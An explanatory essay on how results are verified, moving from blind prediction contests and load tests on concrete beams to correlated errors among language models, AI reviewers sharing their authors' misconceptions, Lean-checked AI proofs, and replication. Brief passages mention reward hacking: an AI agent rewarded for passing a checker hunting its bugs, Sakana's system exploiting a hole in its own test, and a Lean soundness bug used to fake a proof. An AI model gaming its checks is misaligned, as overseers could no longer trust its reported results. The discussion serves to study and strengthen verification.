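Engen and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty, both of which they measure with the ratio of the measured strength to the predicted strength:

- Within-model uncertainty is how much this ratio varies when one modelling method predicts many different specimens.
- Between-model uncertainty is how much it varies when many methods predict the same specimen.

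The first estimate, a typical variation of 13%, came from 769 comparisons from 27 methods. The second, 14%, came from 15 methods that analysts had applied to the same 16 experiments. So the choice of method matters about as much as the remaining error of any one method.

They turn each figure into a factor by which a designer must divide the calculated strength: 1.15 for within-model uncertainty and 1.18 for between-model uncertainty. A designer who has tested a method against relevant experiments can work out a factor from those results. One who picks a method without testing it must apply both factors, which means dividing the calculated strength by about 1.35 and so reducing it by about a quarter.

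These figures come mostly from experiments whose results the analysts could already have known. Engen and colleagues compared them with the blind contests, found no significant difference, and decided against adding an extra factor for blindness. That comparison is weak because it would have missed any difference in spread smaller than a factor of about 2.5. The between-model figure also leaves out errors that all the methods share. On slab strip D2, for example, the spread was 5% but the typical error was 11%.

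### Whether the winner was lucky

Xu and colleagues argue that contests like the one at Berkeley are essentially a lottery. The organisers specified the concrete's compressive strength (its resistance to crushing) but not its tensile strength or its fracture energy, the energy needed to extend a crack, although standard tests for both are cheap. A beam without stirrups fails in shear when a diagonal crack runs through it, and this cracking depends on the two properties the organisers left out. Two concretes with the same compressive strength can differ considerably in tensile strength and even more in fracture energy.

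To show how much this matters, Xu and colleagues ran one finite element model with three descriptions of the concrete that they consider realistic. All three match the compressive strength.

| Tensile strength | Fracture energy | Failure load, no stirrups | Error | Failure load, with stirrups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 MPa | 25.6 J/m² | 511 kN | 3.4% | 2,298 kN | 3.1% |
| 1.87 MPa | 44.9 J/m² | 673 kN | 36.2% | 2,455 kN | 10.1% |
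| 2.25 MPa | 64.7 J/m² | 884 kN | 78.9% | 2,529 kN | 13.5% |

Even an entrant with a perfect model would have had to guess which row applied. The choice matters much less with stirrups, because the steel carries most of the shear and entrants knew its properties. The Toronto predictions follow the same pattern. Their spread was 60% without stirrups and 35% with them.

Xu and colleagues used the scatter in a database of 784 earlier beam tests to estimate that a prediction had a 0.9% chance of being as close as the winner's. Other estimates ranged from 0.14% to 8.46%. If 59 entrants guessed independently with a 0.9% chance each, at least one would come that close 41% of the time (1 − 0.991⁵⁹). With an 8.46% chance each, at least one almost certainly would. A very close winning prediction is therefore poor evidence for the winner's method. Cervenka and colleagues, who say they won at Toronto,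 agree that the most accurate predictions are usually "pure lucky shots".

The three rows are less conclusive about why the other entrants were wrong. Xu and colleagues chose the first description after the test because it fitted the result. Its tensile strength is 1.34, whereas the software used by Cervenka and colleagues generates 2.4 by default for this class of concrete. With 2.4, the Cervenka model was only 12% off. If the true tensile strength was near that value, the model that Xu and colleagues used has a problem of its own. Bažant, one of Xu's co-authors, helped to develop that type of model, and their paper acknowledges that fitting the test afterwards doesn't validate it. Better contests could separate errors caused by missing data from those caused by bad modelling by releasing information in stages. The organisers of the slender-column study gave teams the drawings and standard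 specifications first, then the measured material properties, and finally the monitoring records from the tests.

Suppose two teams had predicted 884 and 870 kilonewtons for the Berkeley beam. Their agreement would be good evidence that neither had mistyped the span or used too few elements, since two such mistakes would rarely produce nearly the same number. But if both had estimated the tensile strength from the compressive strength with the same formula, as engineers commonly do when the tensile strength hasn't been measured, their agreement would not be evidence that the estimate was right. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if two teams predict 511 and 884 kilonewtons for the same beam, at least one is wrong.

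### The arithmetic of two checks

The same reasoning applies to two people or programs that check a piece of work for errors. Let *q* be the share of errors that each check misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is *q*² + *r*·*q*(1 − *q*). If each check misses 30%, this gives:

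| Correlation *r* | Errors both checks miss | Of the errors the first missed, share the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At *r* = 0.5, the share of errors that both checks miss is 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195. That is more than twice the share missed when the checks are independent, and the second check catches only half as many of the remaining errors as you would expect from its own score.

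Correlation between two checks increases the share of errors they both miss, and the increase is proportionally larger when the checks are good. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% if they are independent, but 5.5% at *r* = 0.5. The correlation can also be negative, when each check is strong where the other is weak. For this reason, adding a checker who misses 40% of errors can be better than adding one who misses 30%, if the less accurate checker looks in different places from the existing check.

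### Programs written separately

Software engineers had hoped to exploit independence through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the task. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random inputs.

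The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. One shared fault arose when programmers had to use the angle at one of three points to determine whether the points lie on a straight line. The angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end, and more than one student forgot the zero case. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all occurred at both universities, so studying at different universities did not prevent them. One of the most experienced programmers also wrote a program with several shared faults.

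Knight and Leveson offer two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes there. Or ordinary testing may remove the slips that only one person makes and leave the misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, the more carefully an author has tested the work, the larger the proportion of remaining errors that a similar checker will also miss.

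The experiment covers one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that voting is useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they stress that they tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

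### Whether language models make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers, using the original specification, the 200 entry tests and a million random inputs. Of 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests, and 27 of those programs did not fail on any of the random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

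Most of the faulty programs had trouble with the same geometry problem, finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

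Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program had failed on 10,469 inputs, and without it the average for single programs would be about 173. Voting removed almost all of that program's failures, because the other two members of any group outvoted it. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. About a third of the groups still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each, because at least two of their three programs contained that mistake.

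*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, testing twelve models on 224 programming problems. On average, a program had an 88% chance of being fully correct, and voting in groups of five raised this to 91%. That gain is 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, which implies that voting would have reached about 95% if failures were independent. Models failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allowed. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

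Multiple-choice questions show whether models also choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection (33% expected by chance) and 42% in the other (13% by chance). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

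AI models also tend to make the same errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. This applies to people too, so it doesn't explain the gap unless the human figures come from easier or more varied questions. A correlation between forecasting errors is also a different quantity from *r* in the formula for two checks, so these figures can't be used as values of *r*.

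The findings conflict on whether better models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues find that they do, even when the models come from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. But in the programming study, the strongest models' errors overlapped least with those of other models, though each model remained consistent with itself.

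The type of task may explain the difference. A weak programmer makes common mistakes that a strong one avoids, so the strong one's remaining mistakes are more unusual. Multiple-choice tests include wrong options written to be tempting, and a capable model that errs may be more likely to pick the most tempting one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models appear to err together, because they would agree on an answer that the key marks wrong. Research is more like programming in this respect, because nobody supplies a list of wrong conclusions. That is mildly encouraging, but it is an inference from contest problems with clear specifications, and newer models have replaced many of those studied.

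### When the author and the checker are similar

Shared errors distort AI reviews as well as votes. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and they overrated models from their own developer in particular. If a reviewing agent and a research agent come from the same company, the reviewer could likewise approve a paper based on a misconception that both share.

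The Institution of Structural Engineers' rule that designer and checker must use different language models addresses part of this, but it is less clear how much choosing models from different companies adds. After allowing for other similarities, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points in one collection they studied and 2.2 points in the other. They also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both erred. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so the same textbook mistake can enter all of them.

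Independence also depends on what the checker receives. Suppose an AI agent cleans a set of patient records, drops the patients who left the trial early, and concludes that a drug works. A second model that starts from the cleaned file will probably confirm the result, whichever company built it. The check would be more independent if the second model received the research question and the original records, but not the first agent's code or conclusion, and had to decide for itself how to treat the missing patients. Using a separate company doesn't guarantee an independent analysis either. At Sleipner A, the outside verifier reviewed selected documents instead of running its own analysis.

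Even two complete analyses share the question and the raw data. If the hospital mislabelled the patients, both will be wrong, just as two models of a floor beam are both wrong if the drawing gives the wrong span.

A developer can measure how much two checkers' mistakes overlap by planting errors and recording which ones each checker misses. If each misses 30 out of 100 and 20 of those are the same errors, the correlation between their misses is *r* = (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. With only 100 errors, that estimate is uncertain by about 0.2 either way.

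### Rerunning an analysis many times

Defenders of AI-generated research can reply that a second engineering analysis may take weeks, whereas an AI agent can repeat its analysis a hundred times overnight. Reruns can expose errors that occur by chance. Dowell and Shajihan found that GPT-5 sometimes solved a structural problem correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. In those cases, three runs would have revealed that something was wrong.

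They are much less useful for errors that a model makes consistently. When all the programs in a voting group came from the same model, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that independence would allow, and that five versions did no better than three. A simple example shows why:

1. Suppose an agent gets 20% of problems wrong on a single run. On 10% of problems it has a misconception and is wrong every time. On the other 90% it makes a random slip in one run out of nine.
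2. With three runs and a majority vote, slips decide the answer on only about 3% of all problems, so the total falls from 20% to 13%.
3. With a hundred runs the slips practically disappear, but the total can't fall below 10%.

The hundred runs all agree on the remaining problems. A reader who takes this agreement as confirmation will be most confident where the agent has a misconception.

Reruns are more valuable when each one changes an assumption. Xu and colleagues put three descriptions of the same concrete into one model and got widely different results, which revealed that the prediction depended on a property nobody had measured. An AI agent could do the same with the patient records by repeating the analysis with every reasonable way of handling the patients who left early. If the drug appears to work in some of these analyses but not others, the paper should report that. People seldom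 have time to run dozens of such variations, so this is an advantage of AI-generated research. However, it tests only the assumptions that somebody thinks to vary.

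## Tests of the result itself: load tests, replications and machine-checked proofs

A load test measures the real structure, so its outcome doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions. Varying the assumptions of an analysis only ever produces more analyses. Some AI-generated results can be tested even more decisively, but others won't have a decisive test for years.

### How a load test works

Engineers mostly load-test a building when they have doubts that calculation can't settle, for instance because the drawings are lost or the concrete turned out weak. The American concrete code, ACI 318, gives a procedure for the test. To apply it to the floor beam, suppose 12 of the 20 kilonewtons per metre are dead load, the permanent weight of the floor, and 8 are live load, such as people and furniture.

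1. The engineer sets the load. The total must reach at least 1.15 times the dead load plus 1.5 times the live load, here 25.8 kilonewtons per metre. The beam already carries 12, so the crew has to add 13.8, or about 11 tonnes over the whole span.
2. The crew reads the gauges under the beam no more than an hour before loading starts.
3. The crew adds the load in at least four roughly equal steps. After each step they measure the sag and look for cracks.
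4. The full load stays on for at least 24 hours. The crew takes readings, removes the load, and takes the last readings 24 hours later.
5. The beam fails if concrete crushes or breaks away, or if the cracks suggest that a shear failure is close. Otherwise the result depends on the sag. Under the code's 2014 edition, a beam passes if it sagged no more than its span squared divided by 20,000 times its depth, which is 5.3 millimetres if this beam is 600 millimetres deep. A beam that sagged further can still pass by recovering at least three-quarters of the sag. If it doesn't, the crew may repeat the test after 72 hours, and it must then recover 80%.

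The code sets these limits before the test, so nobody can explain away a bad reading as the Hartford designers did. The recovery rule works because a sound beam springs back when the load is removed, whereas damage such as stretched steel usually leaves a beam partly bent.

At the full test load, the largest bending moment in the beam is 206 kilonewton-metres, compared with 160 at the design load and a calculated strength of 270. Passing the test shows that the beam carried 206 on that day. The engineer still doesn't know whether it would fail at 210 or at 270, or what it will carry after water has rusted the bars for twenty years.

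She has also tested only one arrangement of the load. Weight spread evenly along a beam bends it most in the middle, but a heavy machine beside the wall could produce more shear at the end. The code requires engineers to arrange the load so that it strains the critical regions most. They must therefore already know which regions are critical, and at Sleipner the analysis identified them incorrectly.

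### A thick slab that was much weaker than the code predicted

The University of Toronto broke a strip of slab 4 metres deep for its prediction contest, and the test showed that the 2014 American code dangerously overestimated the strength of thick slabs without stirrups. The strip was 25 centimetres wide, weighed 48 tonnes and rested on two supports 19 metres apart. A jack pushed down on it off-centre, leaving 12 metres on the side without stirrups and 7 metres on the side with them. The side without stirrups failed first, at a jack load of 685 kilonewtons.

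| Rule | Predicted jack load | Compared with the test |
|---|---|---|
| American building code, 2014 | 2,615 kN | 382% |
| Canadian code and American bridge code | 675 kN | 99% |
| American building code, 2019 | 394 kN | 58% |

The 2014 rule went back to 1963, and its authors had relied on tests of specimens that averaged only 34 centimetres in depth. After concrete cracks, stones sticking out of the two faces still lock together and carry shear across the gap. In a thicker slab the cracks are farther apart and wider, so the faces grip less. The Toronto engineers also cast a specimen 30 centimetres deep from the same concrete. It failed at a shear stress 2.8 times higher than the large strip did. Its measured shear strength was 93% of what the 2014 code predicted, against 38% for the large strip. (The gap is narrower in shear than in jack load because the strip's own weight supplies part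 of the shear.)

A load test on an ordinary floor would never have exposed this fault, because the rule was nearly right at ordinary depths. A load test on a very thick slab might have come close to destroying it with little warning. At its highest load, the 4-metre-deep strip had sagged by about a centimetre, or 1/2,000 of its span. At 91% of that load, its widest crack measured 0.9 millimetres. That is more than the 0.4 millimetres engineers usually accept and would have worried a careful crew, but it is tiny for a member that deep when it is about to break.

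The Canadian prediction is almost suspiciously accurate, and on a single beam the best prediction may just be lucky, as the previous section warned. But across 20 specimens from the same laboratory, the measured strength averaged 1.08 times the Canadian prediction, with a variation of 9%, compared with 0.82 and 29% for the 2014 American rule. However, the Toronto group had developed the theory behind the Canadian rule, so similar results from other laboratories would be stronger support.

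After strapping the broken side, the laboratory loaded the strip again, and the side with stirrups held until 2,161 kilonewtons. Some of that gain came from that side's shorter length rather than from the steel. The American code has since added an allowance for thickness, which matters for structures such as the 73-storey Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles, which stands on a slab 5.4 metres thick. Its designers had allowed for the effect of thickness, but they had to rely on rules drawn from smaller specimens because nobody could load a foundation like that until it broke.

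### Girders that were much stronger than the codes predicted

Tests in the Netherlands gave the opposite result. Since the 1950s, Dutch builders have made many bridges from precast girders, joined over the middle supports with concrete poured on site. By current rules, these bridges have too little shear strength near those supports, yet they carry today's traffic without any reported incident. *Experimental results of Delft blind prediction contest on shear behaviour* (Ibrahim, Poliotti and colleagues, 2024) describes loading two full-scale copies, each 15 metres long, until they failed.

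| Rule | First girder: measured ÷ predicted shear | Second girder: measured ÷ predicted shear |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch guideline for existing bridges | 1.82 | 2.68 |
| Draft of the new European code | 2.77 | 2.61 |
| International Model Code, concrete strength 67 MPa | 2.02 | 2.60 |
| International Model Code, concrete strength 70 MPa | 2.88 | 3.73 |

The last two rows describe the same girders. The Model Code has a step at 70 megapascals, and the girders' concrete was close to it, so the team calculated the girders' strength on both sides of the step. Raising the concrete's strength from 67 to 70 megapascals lowers the girders' predicted strength by about a quarter. It is odd for stronger concrete to lower the prediction, and comparing the predictions with a test makes this hard to ignore.

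All the rules underestimated the girders' strength, so comparing them only with each other would have shown rough agreement that the girders were weak. At Toronto the rules' predictions differed so widely that at least one had to be wrong, but only the test could show which. A code that overestimates strength puts people in danger, while a very cautious one makes bridge owners strengthen or replace sound bridges.

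Even these results needed interpretation. The first Delft girder reached a total load of 1,517 kilonewtons, lost strength as its layers began to slide, and then recovered to 1,850. Ibrahim and colleagues counted only the first peak because they reasoned that the jack was clamping the layers together at the second, which would not happen on a real bridge.

The tests also don't show that every such bridge is twice as strong as the rules allow. Both girders failed when the joint between the precast beam and the poured layer opened, and the published comparison leaves out the codes' separate checks on that joint. The factory had taken special care to roughen the joint surface by scattering large stones on the fresh concrete. An old bridge with a smoother joint could fail at a lower load, and only two girders were tested.

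### What Lean checks

A machine-checked proof can be tested more completely than any structure. Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean language at Microsoft in 2013, gives the example of the statement that the square of an odd number is odd.

1. The author defines "odd". A number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1.
2. The author then has to write the square in the same form. Since (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, the whole number needed is 2*k*² + 2*k*.
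3. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems it has already accepted. If one step doesn't follow, it rejects the proof.

Unlike a load test, which covers one beam under one load, this proof covers every odd number. Nobody has to trust its author, whether a mathematician or an AI. People who don't trust Lean's kernel can export the proof and check it with an independently written one.

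The kernel doesn't check whether the author defined the right thing. Suppose somebody types *n* = 2*k* by mistake in step 1. The theorem "the square of an odd number is odd" still passes, because (2*k*)² = 2(2*k*²), but it is now about even numbers and its name is misleading. The checker has verified the proof in the engineers' sense, but only a person who reads the definition can validate it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

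The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether they allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can. An internal model ran as many cooperating agents, in groups that worked on different versions of the problem. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. A researcher at OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

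Outsiders can repeat the check with two commands given on the project's page, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*. One fetches the existing library of mathematics and the other builds the proof. Rechecking doesn't involve writing the proof, so on comparable machines it should take less than those 17 hours.

Human referees take far longer than a computer to check a proof as important as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles presented his proof in June 1993. Several mathematicians began to check it, and two months later a question from one of them exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it and published in May 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts this history and describes how Claude spent 11 days turning a simplified version of the proof into 13 million lines of Lean. The file is so large that a computer reportedly takes about 15 hours to check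 it.

Before AI, formal proofs were too laborious for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) starts from a 2005 estimate that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. He supposes that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so formalizing OpenAI's 166-page paper would take people 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. The Lean version took 17 hours, almost four orders of magnitude less. But this compares people's working hours with a computer cluster's elapsed time, and the factor of 20 is a guess. A reader of Cook's post estimated that the computing for the Lean version cost one or two million dollars and concluded that it was only about ten times cheaper than people. Even that saving, with the proof finished in a day, is enough to change what researchers can afford to check.

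Some mathematicians already wait for a proof to be machine-checked before announcing it, much as structural engineers might keep a bridge closed until it has been load-tested. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had been working on closely related problems with several AI models, announced three results hours before OpenAI's announcement. They held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished verifying it.

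### What people still have to confirm

Since Lean vouches for the steps, reviewers can concentrate on the statement. For Fermat's Last Theorem that is easy, because the statement fits on one line and Lean's library already contained it. Anthropic had a program confirm that the theorem Claude proved matched the library's version. Navier–Stokes takes more care, since the formal statement depends on definitions of fluid motion, smoothness and energy. Several things could go wrong:

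- The theorem must hold for a positive viscosity, the internal friction of the fluid. At zero viscosity the equations become the Euler equations, which are a different problem. OpenAI proves its result for every positive viscosity.
- The outside force on the fluid must be smooth. By 2023 the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under a rougher force. If the formal definition of "smooth" let such forces in, the theorem would be much less of an advance.
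- The definition of energy must be right. In the version for unlimited space, the theorem denies that any smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. If a slip in the definition gave every flow infinite energy, no solution could qualify and the theorem would be true for a worthless reason.

A separate program called Comparator can check a proof against a reference statement, and OpenAI supplies files for this. With this check, no one has to search the whole proof for a changed definition. Someone still has to read the reference statement and decide whether it matches what the Clay Institute meant.

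The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. In two, smooth solutions always exist. In the other two, labelled C and D, they can break down. OpenAI proved C and D. Both allow an outside force, which Scientific American describes as an often-overlooked part of the problem. The proof therefore answers the question as the institute posed it, but not whether solutions can break down without an outside force. It also does not show that water can move infinitely fast, because the equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. For this reason, Quanta Magazine sees no immediate practical consequences.

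### Whether an AI could fool the checker

In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) lists the usual tests for a large AI proof: it passes in Lean, passes a second checking program, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He asks whether passing these tests is enough, since the statement being proved may be wrong or the AI may have exploited a bug.

The second worry turned out to be realistic. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how the security company Trail of Bits "proved" the theorem in a few lines of Lean. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, to save time, by running compiled code. The two methods gave different results for a function that extracts part of a text. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned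 the whole text. A user could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything.

The fault lay outside the kernel. A proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra axiom, which appears when someone lists the proof's axioms in Lean. The Fermat trick would have failed Rute's third test. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days, and OpenAI's project uses a later version than the corrected one.

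A commenter on the Computational Complexity post had heard from better-informed people that such bugs only matter when somebody is looking for them, and that a wrongly written statement is the more likely problem. That seems right for a human author, but an AI agent rewarded for getting past a checker may in effect be looking for bugs, as Sakana's system was when it found the hole in its own test. Listing the axioms and using a second kernel take very little effort, so there's no good reason to skip them.

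### A correct proof that nobody understands

Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations by 22 August, but Buckmaster calls the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for the state of one of the papers they released. A proof can pass Lean's checks without anyone learning why the theorem is true, just as a floor can pass a load test without anyone learning why it is strong. A pass may be enough if people need the theorem only as a step towards another result, but if they hoped to learn a method that works elsewhere, they still have to study the proof.

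A check can't establish where the ideas came from either. Buckmaster had put his drafts into OpenAI's coding tool throughout the project and asked whether the company's model had trained on them. By his account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), he got no answer to that question. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products improved the models. Whether the model learned from his drafts doesn't affect the truth of the theorem, but it does affect how much we can infer from the result about what the model can do without help.

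### An attack that others can confirm

Outside formal proof, people can check a result fastest when they can try it for themselves. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* mentions that in July 2026 Claude found flaws that expert review had missed in two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a candidate American standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, which experts had reviewed for two years but nobody had yet put into use. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model worked with one researcher, and the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

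The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. A key designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. They knew the scheme better than anyone and had the most to lose, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack is sound. A cryptographer can follow an attack step by step and try it on a version of the scheme with short keys, regardless of how the author thought of it.

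The opposite claim, that a scheme is secure, has no such test. Two years without a successful attack showed only that the attacks people had tried did not work, much as a load test covers only the loads the crew applied. People can therefore come to trust an AI-generated attack within a day, but they would have to wait years to trust an AI-generated signature scheme, and a new attack might still break it.

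### Measured improvements in AI models

Some research falls between proofs and slow experiments because a computer can measure the result, but the measurement may not capture what people want to know. Sakana's kernels are one example. Another is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published in August 2026. In the study, AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, looking for ways to make models behave as intended. They reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

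This is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, since anyone with the models and the tests can repeat the measurement. How much it shows depends on which tests the agents could see while they were searching. Agents can try far more methods than people can, and the best of many attempts looks good partly by luck:

1. Suppose that chance typically shifts a method's measured score by 2 points, and that none of the methods really works.
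2. If a human team tries 5 methods, the best will appear to gain a little over 2 points on average.
3. If agents try 100, the best will appear to gain about 5.
4. On a new test, both gains average zero.

The agents seem to win by nearly 3 points even though neither side has found anything. A fair comparison would score both sides on tests that neither used during the search. For small models, such a retest might take days and cost little, so there is seldom a good reason to skip it. Similarly, an engineering laboratory that adjusts its formula to fit one beam has to break another to test it.

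New tests of the same kind leave two further questions open. A model that does better on a test for deception may still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover, and "well-characterized" in the title limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. A method that works on small models may also fail on large ones. The two Toronto specimens were made from the same concrete, yet the code was nearly right for the small one and badly wrong for the large one. AI models differ from slabs and may show no such effect, but finding out requires a test on a large model.

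### Replications that take years

Checking many claims about people, animals or cells requires repeating the experiment. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with samples about five times as large as the originals. Thirteen gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects averaged about half their original size.

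Replication was harder in cancer biology. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) reports on a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. In eight years it completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, or about six experiments a year. According to press accounts, the project cost about $2 million, which is some $40,000 per completed experiment. By the project's combined criteria, 46% of the effects replicated, and for positive findings the typical effect was 85% smaller in the replication than in the original.

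Human scientists wrote all of these papers, so the figures don't measure how often AI-generated findings would replicate. They do show roughly how long replication takes. At its reported pace, the automated research system FARS could write 23 papers in just over two days. Most of its experiments run on computers and are much quicker to repeat than work with mice, but an AI system that proposes findings in biology would soon produce more than any laboratory could replicate.

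AI-generated research could be better documented than human research. None of the 193 cancer experiments was described completely enough for someone else to repeat it, so the replicators had to ask the original authors for details, and some did not help. An AI agent's log can record every setting, which should make a replication quicker to prepare, though it would not shorten the time cells take to grow.

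A replication is also less decisive than a load test. A beam that breaks below the required load is clearly too weak, but a replication can fail because the original result was a fluke, or because the second laboratory used slightly different cells or made a mistake. Even when a replication succeeds, both laboratories may have misread the same effect, and a result in mice may not hold in patients.

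### Claims about systems that don't exist yet

Some AI-generated research concerns AI systems that nobody has built. An agent might argue that a method of supervising models will still work when they are much more capable than their supervisors. Researchers can try the method on today's models, or have a weak model supervise a stronger one. But they can't run the decisive test until the more capable models exist, and by then people may already depend on the method working.

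Engineers have a similar problem with foundations too big to test to failure, so they test smaller specimens and rely on a theory of how strength changes with size. In the Toronto series, the concrete slabs ranged from 11 centimetres to nearly 4 metres deep. A comparable series for a supervision method would apply it to increasingly capable models and record where it starts to fail. The series would have to stop at the most capable model available. Beyond that, reviewers have only their judgment, and *TASTE* found that experienced researchers often disagreed about which safety proposals were worthwhile.

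The table orders the AI-generated results by how quickly a test can settle them, with the load test first for comparison. The times for measured improvements are rough estimates.

| Result | Test | Time to a verdict | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concrete floor | Load test | A few days | Strength above the test load, decay, other load patterns |
| A formal proof | Lean, a list of axioms and a human reading of the statement | Under a day for Navier–Stokes once the Lean version exists, plus the reading | Whether the statement is the intended one, and what the proof teaches |
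| An attack on a cryptographic scheme | Others follow the attack or run it | One day for HAWK | Whether the attack can be improved |
| A faster program | Run it on new inputs and compare it with a trusted version | Hours to days | Inputs that nobody tried, and costs such as memory |
| A method that reduces a measured failure in a model | New tests, then larger models | Days to weeks | Behaviour outside the tests, and models larger than those tested |
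| A finding about people or cells | Replication by another laboratory | Months to years | Whether the explanation is right, and whether it holds elsewhere |
| A claim about future AI systems | Trials on existing systems only | No verdict until the system exists | Whether the trials resemble the future system |

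## Surveys and audits: how often errors occur and where they are caught

A load test or a replication settles one claim at a time, and it isn't practical to run one for every claim. To decide where checking is worth the effort, people also need to know how common errors are, when they arise and how they are usually found. Structural engineers have been collecting records of failures for this purpose since at least the 1970s, but researchers have barely started doing the same for AI-generated papers.

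### Eight hundred cases of damage

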